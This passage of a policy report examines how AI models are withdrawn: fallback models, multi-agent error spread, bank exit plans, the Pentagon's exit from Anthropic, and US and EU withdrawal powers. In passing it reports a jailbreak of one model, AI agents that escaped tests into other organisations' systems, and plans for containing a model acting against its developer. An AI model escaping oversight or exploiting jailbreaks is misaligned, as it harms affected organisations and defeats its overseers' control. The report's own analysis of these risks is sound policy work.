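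The fallback model may also be down. OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) reports that a major outage hit Anthropic's other services on June 23, while Fable 5 was still withdrawn. Customers who had moved to another Claude model may have lost that one too. Using a fallback from another developer doesn't always help. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems during the same 93 minutes on September 3. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed a failure at its Memphis data centre and apologised to other companies that use its computers. Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

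Some tasks should not switch automatically to another model. *The Dependency Inside the Placement Decision*, an essay on AI in finance, advises firms to decide for each task whether to use a less capable model, pass the work to a person or hold it until the first model returns. An agent that drafts payments for a person to approve can use a less capable model, because the person will catch many of its mistakes, but an agent that sends payments itself should probably stop and wait for a person.

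### When one agent depends on another

When one agent loses its model, agents whose own models still work can make mistakes as a result. Suppose a second agent reads the company's books each evening and moves spare cash into a savings account, and a third pays wages from what remains. Because the first agent never recorded the payment for invoice 4471, the second moves $18,000 too much, and the wage payments fail. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents typically accept flawed information from one another without checking it as a human colleague might.

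How the agents are arranged affects how far such an error spreads. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites research in which groups that worked from a shared pool were the most vulnerable, while decentralised groups contained errors better. A circuit breaker can help by stopping work from passing down the chain after a failure. In this example, the savings agent would not move any money until the invoice agent's harness had reported a safe stop.

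Some agents in the chain can keep working. *Dittany* (2026), which describes a method for repairing failed groups of agents, points out that parallel branches may have produced valid work. An agent that answers job applicants, for instance, can continue because it doesn't need the invoice records. But if all the company's agents use the withdrawn model, they will stop together, each at a different point in its task. Staff should then correct the payment records before they restart the savings agent, and check the account before they restart the wages agent.

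### Whether to let tasks finish

A developer could refuse new tasks and let agents finish those they have started. Suppose an immediate cut would interrupt 10,000 tasks that would all finish within ten minutes, and each interrupted task would take $50 of staff time to sort out, for a total of $500,000. If keeping the model on causes $1 million an hour in expected harm, as in the earlier example, waiting ten minutes would cause about $170,000 in expected harm and is worthwhile. At $5 million an hour, waiting would cause about $830,000 in expected harm, and the developer should cut the model off at once. If safe stops reduced the staff time to $5 a task, an immediate cut would cost only $50,000 and would be the better choice at either rate of harm.

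Some agents work for hours, so waiting for them to finish their tasks could delay a withdrawal for most of a day, but letting them finish only the current action would often take seconds. A good stopping point may be harder to find in open-ended work such as programming. *AgentBaton* (2026) found that another model was more likely to take over successfully once the first had produced something that worked, tested it and narrowed down what remained to be done.

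How quickly an agent must be stopped also depends on the fault. If criminals have found a jailbreak, an honest company's invoice agent adds little to the danger, and letting it run for a few more minutes would do no great harm. If the model itself may be pursuing the wrong aims, its next payment could be harmful, so the company should immediately revoke the agent's access to the bank and use ordinary software and staff to close its open tasks.

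A suspect model also leaves behind a history that its replacement may read. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted programming agents and gave the task to a second agent, which needed 20% to 59% fewer steps when it had the first agent's history or notes as well as its files. But Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that a model reading another's full history tends to copy its ways of reasoning and using tools. Giving the model a summary instead reduced the copying. Their experiments covered ordinary habits, such as how often a model checked its work, so it is unknown whether dangerous behaviour would spread in the same way.

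The safest thing to pass on is probably the harness's log of what each tool did, without the withdrawn model's reasoning. The replacement model may do somewhat worse with less information, as the weaker models did in Ganz and colleagues' tests. But it would learn about invoice 4471 from the bank's confirmation, not from the withdrawn model's account of the payment.

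## Whether exit plans written for cloud suppliers work for AI models

European and British banks already had to plan how they would leave a cloud supplier before most of them used AI models for anything important. Other customers of AI developers could borrow those plans if they work for leaving a cloud supplier and leaving an AI model is similar.

### How well cloud exit plans work

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and collects registers of their outsourcing contracts. In the 2024 registers, the ECB found that 9.9% of critical functions did not comply with the European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines, down two percentage points. The guidelines call for exit plans but also cover other matters, such as the right to audit a supplier, so the figure doesn't measure how many plans were missing. It also doesn't measure how many plans would work,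 since a bank can comply with a plan that nobody has tested.

Supervisors do not appear to have published how many exit plans banks have tested, or how long a bank takes to leave a cloud company. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the ECB's plans for 2026 to 2028 include reviewing how well banks could cope with a disruption to their cloud services, inspecting how they manage suppliers, and making follow-up visits to banks with material shortcomings in outsourcing.

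To rehearse a cloud exit in full, a bank would have to build a second copy of its systems on another company's computers and run its business there. Most tests therefore probably cover a single system or consist of staff talking through the plan. Rehearsing the loss of a model takes much less work, because the bank only has to block requests to the model on a test system, so exit plans for models could become more reliable than the cloud plans they are based on.

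But a bank can't plan to leave a model it doesn't know it is using. The European Systemic Risk Board is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Its warning on *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) points out that banks use AI in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and links with other companies, and that these uses are hard to track.

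### Moving data and changing models

Moving data and rebuilding systems make up most of the work of leaving a cloud supplier, but a customer replacing an AI model spends most of its effort finding out whether the new model is good enough.

| | Leaving a cloud company | Leaving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Making the switch | Rebuild systems elsewhere, probably over months | Change the model's name and adjust the instructions, in minutes or hours if the software allows it |
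| Data to move | Databases, backups and logs | Instructions, test cases and recent history |
| Checking the results | The same software should give the same answers | A different model will answer some questions differently |
| Contract terms | A transition period, which the bank can negotiate | Usually between two and six months' notice of retirement |
| Substitutes | A few large companies, or the bank's own data centre | Several developers, if they have enough computing power to spare |

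A bank leaving its cloud supplier would need more than nine days to copy a petabyte of records (a million gigabytes) over a ten-gigabit-per-second line. It would then have to rebuild its databases, networks and access controls around the copy. When a developer withdraws a model, the bank's records stay where they are.

The bank may still lose some of its work. If it paid the developer to adapt a closed model to its own cases, the adapted weights stay with the developer, and the bank keeps only the training examples it supplied. Some search systems also store each document as a list of numbers computed by one particular model. Another model's numbers won't match, so the bank has to reprocess every document with the new model before the search works again.

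Banks also have less control over AI suppliers than the rules on transition periods suggest. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum whose members come from banks, technology companies and research institutes and speak for themselves. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members said that vendors often change their products at short notice and that firms can see little of a model's design or update schedule. Participants at separate roundtables told the Bank that uneven familiarity with regulation had slowed their contract negotiations with AI suppliers.

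Many banks don't negotiate with the model's developer because they use AI that comes inside a vendor's online software. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that consortium members surveyed people in their professional network and found that firms relied more on this kind of AI than on models they hosted themselves. In these cases, the vendor chooses the backup model, if there is one, and the bank has to test it.

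### Why checking takes longer than switching

The fictional British bank with the fraud-screening model cut its switching time to three hours. Suppose it has never measured how much fraud the backup model catches. Switching would keep payments moving, but the bank wouldn't know whether it was releasing stolen money.

To test its backup, a bank needs past payments that it knows were fraudulent. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the backup misses fewer than 1% of the cases in which a criminal poses as a supplier. If the backup misses none of n past cases, 0.99ⁿ must be below 0.05, which requires about 300 cases. If it misses one, the bank needs about 470. The bank can run 300 saved cases through the backup in minutes, but if it has saved none and sees ten such frauds a week, it will need 30 weeks to collect them.

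The bank may have held any payment that the old model gave a risk score above 70. A 70 from the new model may mean a different level of risk, so the bank also has to find a new cut-off and test again. A model may give different answers to the same question on different days, so the bank has to run the test cases more than once. Some mistakes are found only when customers read their statements, weeks after the payment.

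Regulation then requires more people and paperwork. Under its policy SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to rate the risk of each model they use and to have people who did not build the model check it. Consortium members said in June that generative AI is often rated high-risk, which makes it hard to use a lighter check for small changes. They suggested that banks take mitigating factors into account, such as clear limits on what a system can do.

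Nobody seems to have published how long banks take to revalidate a replacement model, so "weeks" is an estimate. Microsoft aims to have a replacement ready for testing about 90 days before it retires a model, which suggests that it expects some customers to need that long.

A bank can do nearly all of this work before an emergency, but the results go out of date faster than those for a cloud plan because the backup model's developer may update or retire it. According to the Bank of England's June minutes, members stressed testing each component as well as the whole system, because suppliers can update models independently. The bank could automatically run a stored set of cases on its backup every week, so that it would learn of a change before it needed the model.

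If a bank loses its model before it has finished checking the backup, it has to either use the backup anyway or go without one. The European Systemic Risk Board described a similar choice over security fixes. If AI uncovers too many serious flaws at once, banks may have to leave some unrepaired or install fixes with less testing and risk an outage. A bank without its fraud model could use the partly tested backup only for small payments and have staff check the large ones.

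### When many firms name the same fallback

A fallback that works for one bank may not work for all of them at once. Suppose three developers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of banks' requests, and each has room for a fifth more than it handles now. If the largest developer withdraws its model, the other two can take on an extra 6% and 4% of all requests, which leaves four fifths of the displaced requests unhandled. A bank testing its fallback alone would not find this problem, because its own requests would fit easily into the spare capacity.

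Consortium members observed in February that few companies supply computing power, which could limit firms' ability to respond when a widely used service fails. In June they described concentration among models and computing suppliers, with "limited alternatives", and said effective testing might have to involve several firms at once. A supervisor could start by asking every bank to name its fallback and adding up how much capacity they all expect to use. Banks could also pay to reserve capacity, although a bank that reserves enough for its whole business is paying for a second model it isn't using.

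Even if a backup model had enough capacity, the banks using it could all be exposed to the same mistakes. If twenty banks move to the same backup in one week and it misses a certain kind of scam, criminals who discover the gap can use it against all twenty. Each bank might see only a small rise in fraud, so the problem may show up only when someone compares firms. Consortium members distinguished this slower kind of problem from an outage, whose effects could spread within minutes.

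Members noted in February that using different models does not always prevent systems from failing together, because the systems may share other dependencies. For example, two developers may rent the same data centre. Some members also worried that shutting off a system could cause wider disruption, and gave the example of a kill switch that also delays payments across the financial system.

### One developer, one government

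If the June order had covered all of Anthropic's models, customers would have lost Opus 4.8 as well as Fable 5. A bank that names an older Claude model as its fallback is therefore prepared for a fault in one model but not for a dispute between Anthropic and a government.

A fallback model from a second developer deals with that problem, unless the order also covers that developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are all American. If the US government applied the June order's terms to every leading American model, a German bank that had prepared to move from Anthropic to OpenAI would lose both on the same evening.

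The European Systemic Risk Board adopted its warning on June 25, when Fable 5 had been off for 13 days. The warning is mostly about attackers using AI against banks, but one weakness it lists in the financial system is reliance on a few AI providers, which themselves rely on cloud companies. The board said the concentration of leading providers outside the bloc exposes the EU to "strategic dependency and geopolitical risk". It wanted the EU to have adequate and timely access to new models, and warned that giving access only to some kinds of institution or some countries would fragment the European market. The next day, the US government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

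Access to new models would help European banks defend themselves, but an agreement to provide access lasts only as long as the other government is willing to keep it. To protect itself against a foreign order, a bank would need a model that no foreign government can switch off, such as an open-weight model running on the bank's own computers. This model may be weaker than the one it replaces, but it does not change until the bank changes it, so the bank's test results stay valid for longer.

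Running such a model takes skilled staff and specialised chips. Consortium members reported strong demand for people with AI skills, in governance and oversight as well as engineering. The European Systemic Risk Board noted that the costs of coping with advanced AI are often fixed, which burdens smaller institutions most. Large banks could probably afford to keep an open-weight model ready, but small ones would more likely have to share one or rely on fixed rules and staff.

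### How the Pentagon left Anthropic

The US government's break with Anthropic is a rare case of an ordered exit with a long notice period. It began with a contract dispute. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*) and announced a six-month phase-out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*).

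Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was much stricter with military contractors. He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security, and said that no contractor could do any business with the company, "effective immediately". The Pentagon itself, which had the most to lose, would keep receiving Anthropic's services for months.

The Pentagon set a formal deadline a week later. On March 6, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by September 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

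Some contractors acted at once. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. The military moved more slowly. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on March 17 that the military would need more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

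*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved. The 180 days had run out eight days earlier, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. The military had moved its most important system, Palantir's Maven, which is used for targeting and intelligence, "months ago".

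The Pentagon seems to have spent much of the six months choosing, installing and testing replacements on classified networks, because it had no second model ready. Changing the model's name in the software can't have taken that long. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. A customer that had already installed and tested a second model could presumably have switched much sooner.

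Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was faster than both. He had helped run the dispute and had reason to describe the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That official was comparing Claude with the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which ChatGPT and Grok had joined only on August 31 (Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The official blamed the difference on features the portal lacked, such as the ability to build agents, rather than on its models.

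Officials do not seem to have published a comparable figure for civilian agencies. The organisations that the government approved for Mythos 5 in June included federal agencies, so at least part of the government was ready to use an Anthropic model four months after the order to stop.

As Judge Gregory Katsas later summarised its case, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks. The Pentagon thought this risk was serious enough to stop using Claude, but it was willing to keep using it in a war while it prepared to leave. The long notice period made sense because the Pentagon did not fear a disaster within hours. The case shows how long an unprepared customer takes to leave, but it offers little guidance on how much notice to give when the model itself is dangerous.

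The courts reached their main decisions when the move was almost over. On August 27, six months after Trump's announcement, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the order to federal agencies and the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She called the supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a separate label under a different law. That decision let the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

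Seventeen former officials from both parties have since asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, warning that it will "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would have little reason to switch back, because it has already installed other models and trained its staff on them. Contractors may go further than the ruling requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

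## Who may order a withdrawal, and what the power does to incentives

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic restricted what the government and its contractors could buy, and two courts have reviewed it. The June order against Fable 5 took the model away from everyone. The government later lifted that order, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

That order relied on export law. The European Union's AI Act is more direct, and has let the European Commission demand a model's withdrawal since August 2, 2026. California's proposed power isn't law yet. Under DORA, regulators can only make financial firms stop using a service. A developer can also withdraw its own model, as far as its contracts allow.

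### How an export rule became an off switch

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what American companies need a licence to export. It normally does this by publishing lists of controlled goods, software and technology, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need.

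The June 12 letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to fear this. But the law firm calls it unprecedented to use the provision to make Anthropic get a licence to serve any foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

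The order covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Harvard Law Review explains that this rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. On the government's reading, Anthropic would have exported Fable 5 to Germany whenever a German engineer in San Francisco used it. The engineer's employer might have broken the rule too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that their internal tools and agents could pass foreign employees' requests to a controlled model. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the order did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

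The government's legal case is weakest on whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau itself said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

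The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, so giving access amounts to giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology because it contains information needed for a cyberattack. This fits the law better, but it would justify blocking all foreign users only if Fable 5's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

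### Challenges in court and in Congress

Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued on June 23. The American company, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so Legion can hardly have depended on it for long. But the case shows that customers may try to challenge an order addressed to their supplier.

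Four members of Congress from both parties had already sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter with 12 questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested all models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

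Lutnick lifted the export controls on June 30 in a letter saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This restored access to the models but did not settle whether the department had the authority to restrict them, so it could presumably send another letter imposing controls.

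### The government's reasons

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's side in June. Rozenshtein quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He denied that it was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, saying, "It was based on our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of the department that makes such assessments. The center had some knowledge of Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic had worked with the government to test them before launch. But officials seem to have had only about a day to examine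 this jailbreak before Lutnick sent his letter.

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review export licence applications, so an application to ship one controlled machine may get a wider review than this order, which withdrew a model worldwide.

### What the European Commission can order

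*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". This is formally a request, but under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can gather strong evidence before ordering a withdrawal. It can demand information, and if the answers are insufficient, its AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets testers have as much access as the developer's own employees, including to the weights. The developer may also have to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

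Oddly, the law sets a clearer test of evidence for safeguards than for withdrawal, which is the more severe measure. Before asking for safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal doesn't mention an evaluation. The Commission would probably want one anyway, because the developer could challenge its decision in the EU's Court of Justice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms.

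The developer also has a right to be heard. *Article 94*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies the procedure from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on checking product safety. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the developer at least ten working days, or two weeks, to respond. The whole June withdrawal lasted only slightly longer. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision.

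Since August 10 the Commission has also had an explicit power to take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can use this power only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence suggesting that the developer has broken the AI Act. The second condition could matter in a case like Fable 5's, because officials who learned of a dangerous jailbreak would also have to show that the developer had probably failed in a legal duty, such as assessing and reducing the risk.

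| | US order of June 12 | Ordinary EU withdrawal | Urgent EU measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal test | Unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use the model | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act |
| Reasons given to the developer | No specific details in the letter | Exact grounds | Exact grounds |
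| Hearing | None required | At least ten working days | As soon as possible, which may be after the decision |
| People covered | Foreigners anywhere | Users in the EU | Users in the EU |

A developer could more easily obey an EU order without cutting off users elsewhere, because it could sort users by location instead of nationality. But none of these procedures requires a transition period or gives customers a hearing before they lose the model. A company that builds on a model can ask the Commission to act by complaining about the model's developer, and it can comment before the Commission closes the resulting case. These rights don't help a company that fears losing the model.

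### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is still asking questions about the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

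On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The proceedings would be about fines. The Commission can ask for a withdrawal without opening them, but there is no sign that it has asked for one.

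Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The AI Office may also lack the staff for a hard case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023 and soon opened several cases against them, but imposed no fines in the first year.

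### Speed and secrecy against a fair procedure

Supporters of the American approach can argue that a procedure is no use if the harm occurs before it ends. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, officials should stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. Secrecy can also help, because a published order describing the jailbreak would teach people how to use it.

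Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they should have this power when a third-party assessment finds "unacceptable risks", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On the night of the order, Anthropic asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in the dispute, but it had taken this position before its model was withdrawn.

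The fear of favouritism was plausible. The administration was already in a court fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's ban, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Even a justified order can look like revenge without published criteria, which would have let outsiders check whether the administration was treating companies alike.

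Much of this conflict is avoidable. Officials have little reason to keep a jailbreak from the developer, who has to fix it, though they have good reason to keep it from the public. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The EU's rules for cases about fines protect secrets in another way, by letting named outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted file if they agree not to pass it on. A similar group could examine the evidence for an emergency order within a day or two while the model stayed off.

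A proportionate response is harder to secure with an export licence, because a licence controls who may receive something and is not designed to require a better filter or a halt to agents. The June order led to a better filter only because the two sides negotiated one, whereas Article 93 lets the Commission ask for safeguards directly.

### Developers' own terms

A developer can withdraw a model without a government order, but it may owe its customers compensation if the withdrawal breaches a contract. Most agreements with AI providers broadly allow them to suspend a service to comply with regulation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). A customer who lost access to Fable 5 in June therefore probably had little claim against Anthropic.

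A clause about regulation may not cover a developer that withdraws a model on its own suspicion. OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement rules allow for such a withdrawal. Anthropic's don't mention it, though individual contracts may. A broad clause makes it easier for a developer to act early, but customers can't tell how much notice they would get.

### Whether recalls discourage people from reporting flaws

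After Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak, Amazon had to remove Fable 5 from its own cloud platform. Kessler disputes that a phone call caused the order, but other people who find flaws could reasonably conclude that reporting one may lead to the withdrawal of a model they use or sell.

A developer that finds a flaw in its own model has more reason to hide it if reporting it could lead to a recall. Suppose a report to the government has a 5% chance of leading to a recall that would cost the developer $200 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $10 million. If the developer has a 20% chance of being caught when it hides a flaw, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make hiding more expensive than reporting. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is large enough for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, which could be fined $300 million, but it applies only if the developer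 has broken the AI Act. If a report led only to a new filter that cost the developer $5 million, a penalty above $25 million would be enough.

Nobody seems to have measured whether people reported fewer flaws after June, and flaws that people keep to themselves don't appear in any count. Developers' actions so far suggest more reporting rather than less. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic opened its programme for reporting jailbreaks and promised to share significant ones with the government and provide staff and computing power for testing. But it made those promises as the government was lifting the order, so they show what Anthropic would agree to under pressure.

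The power may also discourage developers from describing their models' dangers frankly, though this too is only an argument so far. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic had stressed how dangerous models like Fable 5 could be, then argued in June that the jailbreak revealed nothing that other models couldn't do. Both statements could be true, since a very capable model can have a trivial jailbreak. But a developer that wants to avoid a recall might publish less about what its models can do.

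There is better evidence that developers now cooperate more before release. On June 26 another developer, apparently OpenAI, limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company might have done this anyway, because an executive order of June 2 had already asked developers to share new models voluntarily. But it acted two weeks after seeing what could happen to a competitor. Kessler later told Congress that companies which avoided the voluntary route now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

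### Whether some models become too widely used to withdraw

Some reluctance to withdraw a popular model is reasonable. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion catastrophe, if growing dependence raised the cost of a sudden withdrawal from $1 billion to $10 billion, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. But developers and officials may wait for even stronger evidence than this, because a developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model, and officials may expect more blame for a disruption that everyone notices than for a risk that few people understand.

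One frequently cited example is weak evidence that heavy use makes a company afraid to withdraw a model. Scott reports in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that in August 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in ten out of ten direct requests, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. A researcher who reported the problem got only automated replies. The model stayed available, including through Amazon and Microsoft, and handled about 1.17 million API requests on one day that month. Scott's news brief, which seems to have been written partly by an AI, doesn't name the researcher or identify the original test. Even if the account is accurate, a filter could address the explicit content, which would hardly justify an emergency withdrawal. The account suggests only that Anthropic handled a report badly.

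Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, remained in use across US federal agencies after it generated sexualised images of women and children. California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop, and authorities in the EU, India and Malaysia were making inquiries. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch, who works for the campaign group Public Citizen, argued for a pause partly because agencies' use of Grok would otherwise become more entrenched while questions remained open. Branch doesn't show that agencies kept Grok because they needed it, and political favour could explain the decision equally well.

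The Pentagon's use of Claude is stronger evidence that dependence delays action. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk, then kept using Claude in a war for months because it had no tested replacement. OpenAI's return of GPT-4o in August 2025 also shows that users can get a withdrawal reversed, although that withdrawal wasn't made for safety. By contrast, the government moved against Fable 5 within about a day, when hardly anyone depended on it. These cases fit the idea, but they differ in too many other ways to show how much delay dependence causes.

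### Whether firms that expect exemptions prepare less

Letting important users keep a model longer could give them less reason to prepare for losing it. Suppose a hospital group can maintain a tested fallback for $1 million a year. It thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a sudden withdrawal, which would cost it $50 million without the fallback. The fallback saves an expected $2.5 million a year, so it is worth maintaining. If the group believes it has an 80% chance of being exempted, the expected saving falls to $500,000 a year, and the group may decide not to maintain the fallback.

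Organisations on the government's list got Mythos 5 back first, which could have taught companies to spend their money on getting onto the next list. No study has tested whether companies drew that conclusion. Kim's search of public code found that most projects replaced retired models only after the shutdown date, even though they had no exemption to hope for. Neglect therefore probably already explains much of the poor preparation.

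The withdrawal also gave companies a reason to prepare more. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised them to plan for models becoming unavailable and to consider using several, though this could be costly and inefficient (Hengesbaugh, in *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*). Such advice was common in June, but nobody has published figures on how many companies followed it.

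Scott reports that Guidelight AI Standards, a group that assesses AI companies, graded five developers on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its developer. OpenAI scored highest, with three points out of five. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta had published no evidence of a plan. Developers have a legal reason not to publish detailed shutdown plans. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company could be accused of deceptive marketing if it makes a very specific promise and fails to keep it. A company can avoid that risk by promising nothing, but its customers then have to guess what it would do. A law requiring developers to publish a plan would remove that option.

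## A standard for staged shutdown

Customers can find very little in writing about how a developer would withdraw a dangerous model. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on six practices, using only what the companies had published. The practices were logging, effective monitoring, holding back risky actions, circuit breakers, outside review, and a plan for containing a model that escapes control. Guidelight scored each practice from 0 (not implemented) to 5 (fully implemented). OpenAI scored 3 for its containment plan alone, but many reports gave this as its overall score. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) corrects them using Guidelight's table. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the best overall grade, a C+, with 2.50 points each. Google got a D+ with 1.50, xAI got a D− with 0.83, and Meta failed with 0.67.

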